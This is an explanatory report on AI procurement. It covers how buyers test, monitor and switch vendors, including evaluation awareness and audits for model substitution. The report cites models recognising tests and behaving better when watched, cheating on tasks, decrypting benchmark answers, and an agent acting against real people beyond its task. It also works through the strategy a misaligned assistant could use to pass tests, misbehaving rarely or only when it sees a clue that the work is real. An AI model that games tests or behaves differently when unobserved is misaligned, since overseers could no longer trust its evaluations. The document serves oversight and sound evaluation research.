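If a misaligned assistant wrote harmful code on a fixed 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A clean record would therefore seem to almost prove that the assistant was safe.

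A strategic assistant would choose a lower rate. Suppose it can't tell tests from use, so it has to misbehave at the same rate *p* in both. It gains 1 from each harmful act in use and nothing from good work or from failing the tests. Its expected gain is the chance of passing times the number of harmful acts that follow:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000 × *p*

A higher *p* means more harmful acts if the assistant passes, but a smaller chance of passing. The assistant's best choice is *p* = 1/1,001, or about one input in 1,000. It then has about a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it commits about ten harmful acts. After a clean record, the company should lower its estimated probability that the assistant is misaligned only from 50% to 27%. The tests still do a lot of good, because they catch a misaligned assistant 63% of the time and force it to behave well on 99.9% of inputs.

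An assistant that can always tell tests from real use can pass every test, however often it misbehaves in use, and running more tests won't reveal the misbehavior.

Partial knowledge has less obvious effects. Kovařík and colleagues analyze it using a version of an earlier model by Eric Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen. On each input, the assistant either sees a clue that proves whether it is in a test or in real use, or sees no clue. If clues are fairly likely in use, an input without one is probably a test. The assistant's best plan can then be to behave perfectly until it sees a clue that could appear only in use. With this plan, it never fails a test, however many the company runs, because no test contains that clue.

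The clue can be rare. With 1,000 tests and the same gains as before, waiting for it is the best plan if it appears in at least one in 1,001 uses. For a tax assistant, the clue might be a notice about a law passed after the vendor built the system, or a caller mentioning that morning's power cut.

If the clues appear in the tests instead, an input without one is probably real, so the assistant misbehaves on it. Only tests without a clue can catch this, so adding more of those helps. The table applies the model to four cases, using invented clue rates in the two middle rows.

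| What the assistant can recognize | Chance of passing | Harmful acts after passing 1,000 tests | Harmful acts after passing 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 10 | 1 |
| 99% of tests, but no real uses | 37% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.5% of real uses, but no tests | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| Everything | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the second row, ten good tests would have served the company as well as its 1,000. A buyer with a limited budget should therefore spend more on making each test convincing before paying for additional tests. In the third row, the buyer should look for features of ordinary work that the trial lacks.

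The same arithmetic gives a more encouraging result for a vendor that could answer some questions with a cheaper model. The assistant in the example gains nothing from good work, but a vendor also earns money on honest answers. If an honest answer earns even 0.1% as much as one from the cheaper model, and the vendor loses the contract the first time it is caught cheating, its best choice by this calculation is never to cheat. This holds only if the vendor can't tell which questions the buyer will check.

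In the model, the company recognizes every harmful act and rejects the system after the first. Real buyers can't be that strict, because good systems make mistakes. With a 95% accuracy floor like California's, an assistant capable of 97% could answer 2% of questions carelessly and still pass at least half the time, even if it couldn't tell which questions were tests. Kovařík and colleagues make a similar point about systems that do harm in ways the evaluator misses or attributes to something else. They present their models as illustrations and warn against concluding that a large enough test can reduce harm to any level the buyer chooses.

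### How well AI systems recognize tests

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by showing a model the record of a conversation and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, did this with 12 models, 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. They used 20 questions, 16 new and four from an earlier study. A few were indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone. For each model, they picked the set of up to five questions that worked best on a sample of the records.

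Their main measure is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.50 and perfect recognition 1.00. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, though *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model in that study still did worse than a simple human baseline.

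Even a score of 0.76 can be useful to a strategic system, because it can choose to misbehave only when it is most confident that the work is real. Suppose a model's impressions of tests and of real work each follow a normal distribution with the same spread. A model scoring 0.76 could pick out about 1.8% of real uses while mistaking only one test in 1,000 for real work. In the game above, that would let it commit about 180 harmful acts instead of ten, with the same 37% chance of passing. A model scoring 0.89 could commit about 880. Real impressions may not follow these curves so far from the average, so the figures are only a rough guide.

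Whether a test looks real to a model can depend on what the researcher asks it. Li and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 records from GDPval, a set of realistic professional tasks, and from a small set of software repairs. The model almost never identified them as tests when asked whether the motive was to get practical work done or to measure performance, but it identified most of them when asked where the conversations came from. Although the tasks were realistic, something else about the records showed that they came from tests.

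These scores measure what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted. Another method is to count how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. Developers report such figures in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. According to Li and colleagues, the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported a rise from 20% to 80% during training, and Apollo Research found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests for scheming. Models may recognize tests more often than these figures suggest, because they can do so without mentioning it in writing.

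Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look there for signs of test recognition that don't appear in its written output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined, with scores above 0.7. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's output so often mentioned being tested.

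*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. A laboratory called Neo Research made the finding, and the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). A buyer therefore can't avoid the problem by choosing a vendor from another country.

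### Whether recognition changes behavior

A system that recognizes a test but behaves the same anyway doesn't harm the buyer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied this at OpenAI by comparing agents' decisions in safety tests with their decisions in similar real work, when they came across a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task.

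All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas Volkswagen's cars did better in tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was for. Telling an agent only that it was being tested had no significant effect. Telling it the test's correct purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction. For example, a model that thinks the test is a puzzle about getting around obstacles might ignore a restriction that it would respect in real use.

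*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect from a single sentence. In the experiment, Anthropic's Claude Fable models received a task with an obvious way to cheat. Adding a sentence to the instructions describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

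This may be consistent with OpenAI's finding that mentioning a test makes no difference, because the added line also hinted that the test was about conduct, and OpenAI found that such information does matter. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and the comparison covers one task. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming test that wasn't designed to tempt it. If the result holds up, some of the low cheating rates in obvious honesty tests will overstate how honest models are at work.

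Evidence also suggests that recognizing a test causes some of the good behavior. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes research in which models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned a test, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. Li and colleagues cite several experiments that changed models' safety-related behavior by altering the internal signals associated with being tested.

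Recognizing a test of ability can also raise a model's score on it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a public web-search test and decrypted its answers. A private trial has no published answers to find, so this kind of cheating is mostly a danger for buyers who rely on public tests.

As with gaming, the buyer may choose the wrong system if the gap between trial and use is larger for some systems than for others. OpenAI found that this gap varies between models.

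Nearly all of this evidence concerns safety and honesty. None of these experiments shows that a system answers ordinary tax questions less accurately when it takes them to be real, and most systems have no obvious reason to. Evaluation awareness is therefore a bigger problem when choosing an agent with access to files, payments or email than when choosing a tool that drafts replies. Such agents are also getting harder to oversee in general, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute.

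### Tests drawn from real work

Hidden questions keep a vendor from preparing, but they can still look like test questions. A buyer can make them more realistic by taking them from its own records. The tax department could replay last month's questions with the typing errors, missing details and changes of subject left in.

Replaying long conversations is harder. Williams, Raymond and Carroll at OpenAI proposed removing the last reply from a real conversation and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that the earlier replies still affect whether the conversation looks real. All the models they tested tended to judge conversations with Claude to be more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models, even after the researchers replaced as many as nine messages. A buyer that replays its current assistant's conversations to a rival may therefore give the rival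 a clue that it is being tested. Starting each conversation from the caller's first message avoids this, but then someone has to play the caller.

Privacy limits how much real work a buyer can share. A trial with three vendors could give taxpayers' records to two companies that won't win the contract. Blacking out names and account numbers protects callers but makes the questions look like test material. Replacing them with realistic invented details would be less conspicuous, as long as the details fit the rest of the conversation.

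A buyer can check its own trial for clues before using it. It could mix 100 trial conversations with 100 real ones and ask several models to sort them. Guessing would get about half right, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a model that sorted 65% correctly would be detecting some difference between the two sets. Li and colleagues argue that a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

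### Trials inside live use

The most convincing trial uses live work. In a shadow trial, the buyer sends each rival system a copy of every incoming question but gives the caller only the current system's answer. Callers run no risk from a rival's bad answer, and every rival gets the same work on the same day. The method suits tools that answer questions better than it suits agents, because an agent whose emails never go out and whose payments never arrive may detect that its actions have no effect.

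Giving each rival a random share of the actual work removes that clue but puts users at risk. If a rival that is right 90% of the time takes 2,000 calls from a current system that is right 95% of the time, about 100 more callers will get a wrong answer. Having staff check each draft, as they did in California, reduces the harm but takes up some of the time the assistant is supposed to save.

A trial of an agent can harm people who have nothing to do with the buyer. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the institute gave agents internet access to provide them with the tools a real attacker has. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that their task did not call for. The institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests, then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring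 tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. An office agent in a buyer's trial is much less dangerous than one told to attack computers, but it can still delete a file or email a customer. A buyer should give it access to real systems gradually, starting with actions that staff can undo.

### Checks without warning

A vendor nearly always knows about a trial before adoption, since it has to sign an agreement and set up accounts. SymSoft even ran the tests itself. Making the trial realistic can't hide it from the vendor, although it may hide it from the AI system. But the buyer can conceal which part of the work it will score. If a vendor handles 5,000 live questions and the buyer later scores a random 500 of them, the vendor has to do well on all 5,000.

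After adoption, the buyer can keep scoring answers this way, much like the random audits discussed earlier. The buyer should use the normal connection and choose which answers to score after the system has given them, so that neither the vendor nor the system has a test to detect, unlike the hospital staff, who could see the inspectors.

A buyer could also make real use look more like a trial. If a sentence about testing makes a system behave better, the buyer can leave it in the system's instructions permanently, so that it no longer distinguishes a trial from real use. This takes almost no effort, but Fable 5.1 barely responded to such a sentence, and a system that received it every day might stop responding to it.

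Scoring ordinary answers works poorly for rare events. If a question that could expose someone's tax records comes up once in 5,000 calls, a random sample of 2,000 calls has a 67% chance of missing it entirely. The buyer can search its records for past cases and, if there are too few, write new ones. But an invented case is easier to recognize as a test than an ordinary question is, so the trial is likely to be least realistic for the questions where a mistake would do the most harm.

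## Whether buyers can detect a changed system after adoption

A buyer can measure how well a system works now by scoring its ordinary answers. To hold the vendor to its trial result, the buyer also has to notice when the system becomes worse than the one in the trial, and to tell a real decline from an unlucky month. The chance of noticing is the *p* in the deterrence condition.

### How a service changes behind the same name

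A vendor can change a system by using a smaller model, giving the system less time to think, installing a new version, or rewriting the instructions that accompany every question. It can also quantize the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Sometimes the system may change because something breaks.

Some of the best-documented declines were accidents. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made Claude worse in August and September 2025. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for very long documents. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The company's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited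 engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

A customer would have struggled to measure this. Suppose, for illustration, that the misdirected requests were answered correctly 50% of the time instead of 90%. Overall accuracy would have fallen by 0.3 percentage points at first and by 6.4 in the worst hour. Follow-up questions also tended to go to the same wrong server, so a buyer that ran all its tests in one session could have seen either a very poor system or one that worked normally.

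A second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes choices and mistakes that affected the company's programming assistant in spring 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten delays, and told users it had done so. A bug in another change made the assistant repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning. Then a new instruction to keep answers short, which had passed weeks of internal testing, was found to lower scores by 3% on one of a broader set of tests. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by April 20. None of them affected the API, which developers use to reach the model directly, so a buyer testing through the API would have missed the problems in the product its staff were using.

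Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, but customers can't check this. In June 2026 it did limit one kind of help on purpose. According to the safety report for Claude Fable 5, quoted by Willison, the company would make the model less effective at developing frontier language models, by methods such as altering the user's prompt, and would not show users when this happened. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). After protests it made the limits visible, and flagged requests now fall back to an older model. The aim was safety rather than savings, and a tax department's work would not have triggered the limits. But a vendor could use the same methods to reduce quality on a narrow set of questions, and average quality across all the buyer's work would barely change.

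### Repeating the trial's tasks

Ordinary software monitoring doesn't catch such changes, because it counts failed requests, and a worse answer still arrives on time. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4 in 2023. Developers reported that it had begun following instructions and writing code differently, though no update had been announced and no monitoring alert went off.

The simplest remedy is to keep back some of the trial's tasks, sealed from the vendor, and run them after adoption. How many the buyer needs depends on the size of the fall it wants to notice. Suppose the system got 90% right in the trial and the buyer wants to notice a fall to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall. If it uses different tasks before and after, the number it needs each time is

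*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracy rates. The values of *z* come from the normal distribution and are 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 for an 80% chance of detection. So

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 538

| Fall in accuracy | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the fall | Tasks needed each time |
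|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 5% | 80% | 155 |
| 90% to 85% | 5% | 80% | 538 |
| 90% to 85% | 1% | 90% | 1,133 |
| 90% to 89% | 5% | 80% | About 11,600 |

If a staff member takes two minutes to score each answer, scoring 538 answers takes about 18 hours, which a buyer can manage every quarter. Most buyers cannot detect a fall of a single point.

A buyer needs fewer tasks to detect a change if it runs the same ones during the trial and after adoption, because a hard question is equally hard both times and only the results that change are informative. If 8% of the answers go from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, about 270 tasks are enough to detect the decline. But a vendor can store the questions it has seen and make sure its system keeps answering them well, so the buyer should reuse old tasks only to compare their results with those on new tasks.

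Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A buyer that tests an unchanged system every month, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The buyer can run a second batch of tests to check the first alarm. It can also accumulate evidence across tests, as the monitoring system in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) does. Such methods keep a running score that starts at 1 and does not rise on average while the service stays the same. If the service never changes, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the buyer checks it.

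### Comparing whole answers

Marking an answer right or wrong discards most of what it could reveal about the system that wrote it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole answers with a two-sample test, a statistical check of whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. The buyer puts the same questions to the service and to a trusted reference copy of the model, several times each because answers vary at random. It then takes pairs of answers to the same question, counts the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of a word), and calculates

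distance = average match within the reference answers + average match within the service's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

If those averages are 12, 14 and 10, the distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10), or 6. To judge whether 6 is large, the buyer shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the buyer concludes that the service differs from the reference.

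In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test had a median 77.4% chance of catching changes such as compression. They then applied it to 31 services from nine companies hosting Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the model Meta had published, some by more than an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than $1.

Those services are now out of date, but the results still show two limits of such a test. Together AI passed every time even though it said that it compressed models, so a pass doesn't prove that nothing has changed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which did not see the results before publication.) Nor does a failure prove that the service is worse, because the distance was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on a programming test.

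The cost has since fallen further. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. They used five very simple prompts that asked for a choice from a short list, such as a number or a color. Models have persistent habits when asked to pick at random. Suppose the genuine model picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 replies, and the relay's model picks it in 18 of 50. If the relay were serving the genuine model, a gap that large would arise less than once in 1,000 audits.

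An audit that sent five prompts 50 times each cost between $0.003 and $0.048. Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. For the four models whose costs they studied, the audit was right more than 99.5% of the time. That average is a poor measure of false alarms, because 15 of every 16 comparisons involved a substitute. Minor changes to a service's settings also caused some models that had not been replaced to fail, and the test can't show whether a failure comes from a different model, an added search tool or a hidden instruction.

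Both methods need a reference to compare with. For an open model like Llama, anyone can run a copy. For a closed model that a relay resells, the developer's own service can act as the reference. A buyer that gets a closed model directly from its developer has neither reference, but it can save a large set of answers during the trial and compare later ones with those. This would reveal a change since the trial, but not whether the vendor was running the model it named during the trial. An assistant that answers only tax questions may refuse to pick a color, so the buyer would need tax questions with a few possible short answers.

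### What checks on hosted models have found

Developers of open models have their own reason to check the companies that host their models, because a badly run copy damages the model's reputation. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes such checks. They focus on tool calls, the messages a model sends to make another program do something, such as look up a record. A tool call in the wrong format usually fails. In November 2025, Moonshot sent 4,000 requests to each service and recorded the share of tool calls in the right format, according to its *K2 Vendor Verifier*.

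| Service or software | Correct format, Kimi K2 0905 | Correct format, Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| vLLM (free hosting software) | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| SGLang (free hosting software) | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

A buyer that tried an agent on Moonshot's service and then received it through a weaker host would have gotten a much worse system under the same name. DeepInfra's results show that a host that performs well with one model may not do so with the next.

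Dishonesty probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Free software that anyone can inspect had much the same problem as several commercial hosts, and Moonshot advised them to add a feature that forces output into the right format. An engineer writing in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* tried to reproduce Moonshot's results and at first got "shockingly different" ones. In 2026, Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reported that wrong settings for how a model picks its words explained a significant share of the anomalies users had noticed. It also found widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and other companies'. Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, but it publishes its testing tool and half of the test questions, so they can check most of its work.

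Moonshot also had to allow for randomness. Repeated runs of its own K2 0905 service averaged only 84% agreement on when to make a tool call, on a measure that combines missed and unnecessary calls. Moonshot therefore accepted any host that scored above 80%. Nebius scored 50.6%, far too low to be due to chance. A buyer can set its own limit the same way, by running the winning system several times during the trial and recording how much the results vary.

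### Where the methods fail

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the main detection methods against several ways a vendor could evade them. Asking a model what it is was nearly useless. Models usually gave the correct family name but not their size or whether they had been compressed, and a hidden instruction to claim another identity often worked. Software trained to recognize a model's style distinguished compressed models from the originals with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

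A substitute model is harder to detect when it handles only some requests than when it handles all of them. When a provider sent 20% of requests to a compressed version of a large Llama model, the two-sample test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest provider. The test would therefore do little to deter this kind of substitution.

But the harm in that case was also small. Compressing Llama 3 70B lowered its score on a broad knowledge test only from 78.2% to 77.8%. The smaller Llama 3 8B lost more on difficult mathematics, falling from 20.4% to 15.2%. Moonshot includes long mathematics problems in its checks because they reveal compression damage that does not show up in short tests. A buyer worried about compression should therefore repeat its hardest and longest tasks, even if they are a small part of its work.

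Mixing in a much weaker model saves more money, but an accuracy test can deter this even if the test often misses it. The vendor that would save $0.6m a year by switching entirely to a cheaper model would save about $0.12m by switching for only 20% of questions. If the cheaper model is right 75% of the time, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. A comparison with 538 tasks each time would catch this drop about 46% of the time and wrongly flag an honest vendor 5% of the time. With $4m at stake, cheating adds about $1.6m to the vendor's expected loss, far more than it saves. This assumes that the buyer can impose the full penalty after a failed test, and one failed test is weak grounds for doing so.

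Token probabilities give a more sensitive check. Some services report the probability the model assigned to each token it chose, and compression shifts these numbers even when the text stays the same. Cai and colleagues judged this the strongest software method, but the numbers also vary with the hardware and the hosting software. The buyer also needs a reference copy, and many providers don't release the numbers. In March 2025, OpenAI reported them for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service reported none.

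*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to get much of that sensitivity from text alone. The method looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice between them is. At a temperature of *T*, the model picks the first token with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*d*/*T*)), where *d* is the first token's internal score minus the second's. If *d* moves from 0 to 0.1, the probability rises from 50% to 52% at a temperature of 1, but to 88% at a temperature of 0.05. At the lower temperature, a tiny change in the model becomes obvious after a few dozen replies. In tests, the method performed as well as those that use token probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that uses only text. It will react to harmless changes too, so it is best used to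 decide when to run the slower test of accuracy.

The cheapest checks are also the easiest for a vendor to recognize. For example, a check might ask an assistant to choose a color 50 times, which nobody in a tax office would do in ordinary work. A vendor could spot such requests, or questions from a public benchmark, and send them to the genuine model, much as Volkswagen's cars recognized emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. Cai and colleagues point out that a vendor could also fake token probabilities when it suspects an audit. A buyer can spread its checks over many accounts and days and write them like ordinary work, but then each check costs more and reveals less.

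Attestation avoids this problem by checking the machine instead of the answers. Some recent chips can run a model in a sealed area and issue a signed record of the software and model inside it. The buyer compares this record with the one from the trial. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way and found that the first word took 9–16% longer to appear. Total output fell by 15% when the server handled one request at a time, but by only 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to commercial use. The vendor has to agree to attestation, and the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A record that covers only the model would not have revealed any of the three Claude Code problems, which lay in the software and instructions around the model.

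### Updates that help some tasks and harm others

Buyers want many of the changes made to a system, and most changes are neither fraudulent nor faulty. But an update can harm a buyer even if average accuracy stays about the same. Suppose 70% of calls are about sales tax and 30% are about fuel tax, and the assistant answers 90% of each correctly. If an update raises accuracy to 94% on sales tax and lowers it to 80% on fuel tax, fuel-tax callers get twice as many wrong answers. Overall accuracy falls only to 89.8%, a change too small for any affordable test of the average to detect.

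The buyer has to test each topic separately. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes 155 tasks per topic each time, at a 5% false-alarm rate. With ten topics, that rate gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Cutting the rate to 0.5% per topic lowers that chance to about 5% but raises the number of tasks to 292 per topic, or 2,920 for all ten.

A buyer that can't afford this has to choose its questions carefully. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, propose combining existing records with a small number of extra trials, or probes, aimed at the situations that the records cover poorly. They measure poor coverage by

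Ψ = Σ *d*² / *q*

where *d* is how often a situation will come up in use, *q* is its share of the combined data, and the sum runs over all situations. Ψ equals 1 when the two match and grows without limit if the data leave out something common. The largest error that their theory allows in the estimate of performance, measured as a mean square, is proportional to Ψ divided by the amount of data.

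Suppose staff have already scored 1,000 answers, of which 80% were about sales tax, 15% about fuel and 5% about tobacco, while the real shares of calls are 50%, 30% and 20%. Then Ψ is 1.71. If staff score another 1,000 answers with the same mix, Ψ stays at 1.71, and the 2,000 answers give no better a guarantee than about 1,170 answers whose mix matches the calls. If the buyer instead chooses 200 on sales tax, 450 on fuel and 350 on tobacco, the combined mix matches the calls exactly and Ψ falls to 1.

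After each batch of probes, the full method updates its estimate of which situations the agent will reach and uses that estimate to choose the next batch. This matters for agents because a tester can't place an agent halfway through a long task and has to lead it there through earlier steps. In two simulated environments and on records from self-driving cars, the method estimated performance more accurately than the alternatives Li and colleagues tried.

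The paper did not test its method on hosted language models, and the method assumes that the auditor knows how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation, which the buyer of a closed system doesn't know. The buyer can still use the main idea by asking its next questions about the topics where it has the fewest records. If it also focuses on topics with bad early results, it should confirm any drop in performance with new questions, because the topic with the worst results out of ten will usually look worse than it is.

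## Whether buyers can replace the winner

A buyer that confirms a decline can complain, claim a penalty or switch to a rival. A vendor will fear a switch only if it believes the buyer would make one, which depends on the switching cost. Suppose a rival's system would be worth $100,000 a year more to the tax department than the current one, but switching would cost $300,000. If the department expects to use the new system for three years, it would only break even. The current vendor can therefore fall up to $100,000 a year short of its rival and keep the work, even if it won the work by gaming the trial.

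### What a buyer has to replace

Most of the switching cost lies in what buyers and vendors build around an AI model, and changing the model itself can be easy. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that the change takes minutes on a classified network, while retraining people who rely on the old model takes much longer.

Part of the work of replacing an AI model is reworking software. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, so someone has to retest them and often rewrite them. Maven, the Defense Department's targeting program, runs on a Palantir platform. Palantir built the platform's prompts and automated workflows partly with Anthropic's Claude Code. When the department banned Claude in March 2026, a source told Air Force Times (2026) that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the department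 stood to lose agents they had created to search large amounts of data.

Stored work and staff habits also make it hard for buyers to switch. Past conversations, uploaded documents and saved projects may not transfer cleanly to a rival's product. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist, said she would weep if she had to destroy the Claude account holding her projects, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. She thinks that cheap AI offers may not tie agencies to one product technically, but that staff used to a tool will resist leaving it.

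Security approvals can take the longest. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement for an existing military system could take 12 to 18 months.

A buyer that gets its model through another company can sometimes avoid much of the work of switching. California could ask SymSoft to replace Claude with another model and keep the same screen, phone connection and contract. That would help if the model had gotten worse, but not if SymSoft were the problem. A vendor that can change models easily may also become harder to replace.

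### Low prices first, high prices later

Farrell and Klemperer's (2007) survey of the economics of switching costs, *Coordination and Lock-In*, describes a pattern called "bargains-then-ripoffs". Suppose two equally good vendors each spend $1m a year to provide a service, and changing vendors would cost the buyer $0.3m. In the second year the incumbent can charge almost $1.3m, because switching to a rival that charges $1m would cost the buyer $1.3m in all. Both vendors foresee this extra $0.3m and compete for it in the first year, which pushes the opening price down to $0.7m. Ignoring interest, the buyer pays $2m over the two years, the same as it would have paid with no switching cost.

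A low opening price therefore does not prove that the buyer will lose money overall. But vendors competing for new customers may not discount by as much as they later earn from locked-in ones. Lock-in also keeps customers from switching when a rival becomes better, which is probably the larger risk with AI because the leading model changes so often. An agency that pays almost nothing also has little reason to hold a careful trial first.

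US agencies have recently been through the first half of this pattern. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency, and other companies made similar offers. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to AI tools. The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offers were due to end on September 30, 2026. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list last updated on November 25, gives the current terms.

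| Service | Introductory price per agency | Current price | Current terms end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | $1 | 50% off metered use | December 2028 |
| Anthropic's Claude | $1 | 40% off metered use | January 2029 |
| Google's Gemini | $0.47 | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI's Grok | $0.42 | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

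The move to metered prices sharply raises costs for a large agency. If 5,000 employees each use $10 worth of ChatGPT a month at list prices, the agency now pays $300,000 a year after the discount, up from $1.

That still isn't good evidence of overcharging, because the old price was far below any plausible cost. OpenAI's new agreement has no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment, according to GSA, so an agency can leave without breaking a contract. The agreement also offers every eligible agency the same discount. Farrell and Klemperer point out that a vendor that has to charge old and new customers the same price can't exploit the old ones freely, since a high price drives new ones away. Three rivals still charge less than a dollar.

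Tillipman is more worried, arguing in a March 2026 paper that agencies would lose their bargaining power at renewal and should secure terms while the low prices lasted. Federal purchasing rules already include a warning against this kind of below-cost introductory pricing. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected vendors to base renewal prices on how much agencies had used the tools. A vendor with usage records knows which customers depend on it most, although a single governmentwide discount makes that knowledge harder to exploit.

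GSA counts about $1.4 billion in savings from its AI agreements, or roughly $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access. That probably overstates the savings, since agencies were unlikely to buy so many licenses at full price. A better test will come when the discounts end. Until then, agencies will still pay more if the list price rises, because the discount is a percentage.

### Closer rivals

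A buyer's threat to leave also depends on having a good alternative. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) found that AI buyers have many more good alternatives than they did two years ago. They used Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organizations and averaged the results over eight kinds of task, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the 10th fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%.

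The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader on Arena's scale rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, so companies releasing several models at once don't explain all of the increase in models near the top. A model 100 points behind the leader wins 36% of their comparisons.

Raman and colleagues explain the convergence by diminishing returns. A developer that is far behind in coding can still make easy improvements there, while the leader has already made most of them. In their data, each additional 10 points by which a developer trailed the leader in a category went with an extra 4.8 points of improvement in its next release. Regression to the mean could produce a similar pattern, because an unluckily low rating tends to be followed by a higher one, but their checks suggest that noise doesn't explain all of it.

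Developers kept some of their strengths. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer scored above its expected score in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, consistently did better in creative writing than their overall level would predict. A buyer can therefore find several systems of similar overall quality and still have good reason to prefer one for its own work.

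Usage has spread out as well. OpenRouter is a service that lets programmers reach many companies' models through one connection. Raman and colleagues measured how widely its customers spread their use with

effective number of developers = 1 / Σ (share of tokens)²

Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers grew 2.7-fold and the effective number of models grew 2.4-fold. The effective number depends on how evenly tokens are divided, so two developers with half the tokens each count as 2, while two with an 80% and 20% split count as about 1.5.

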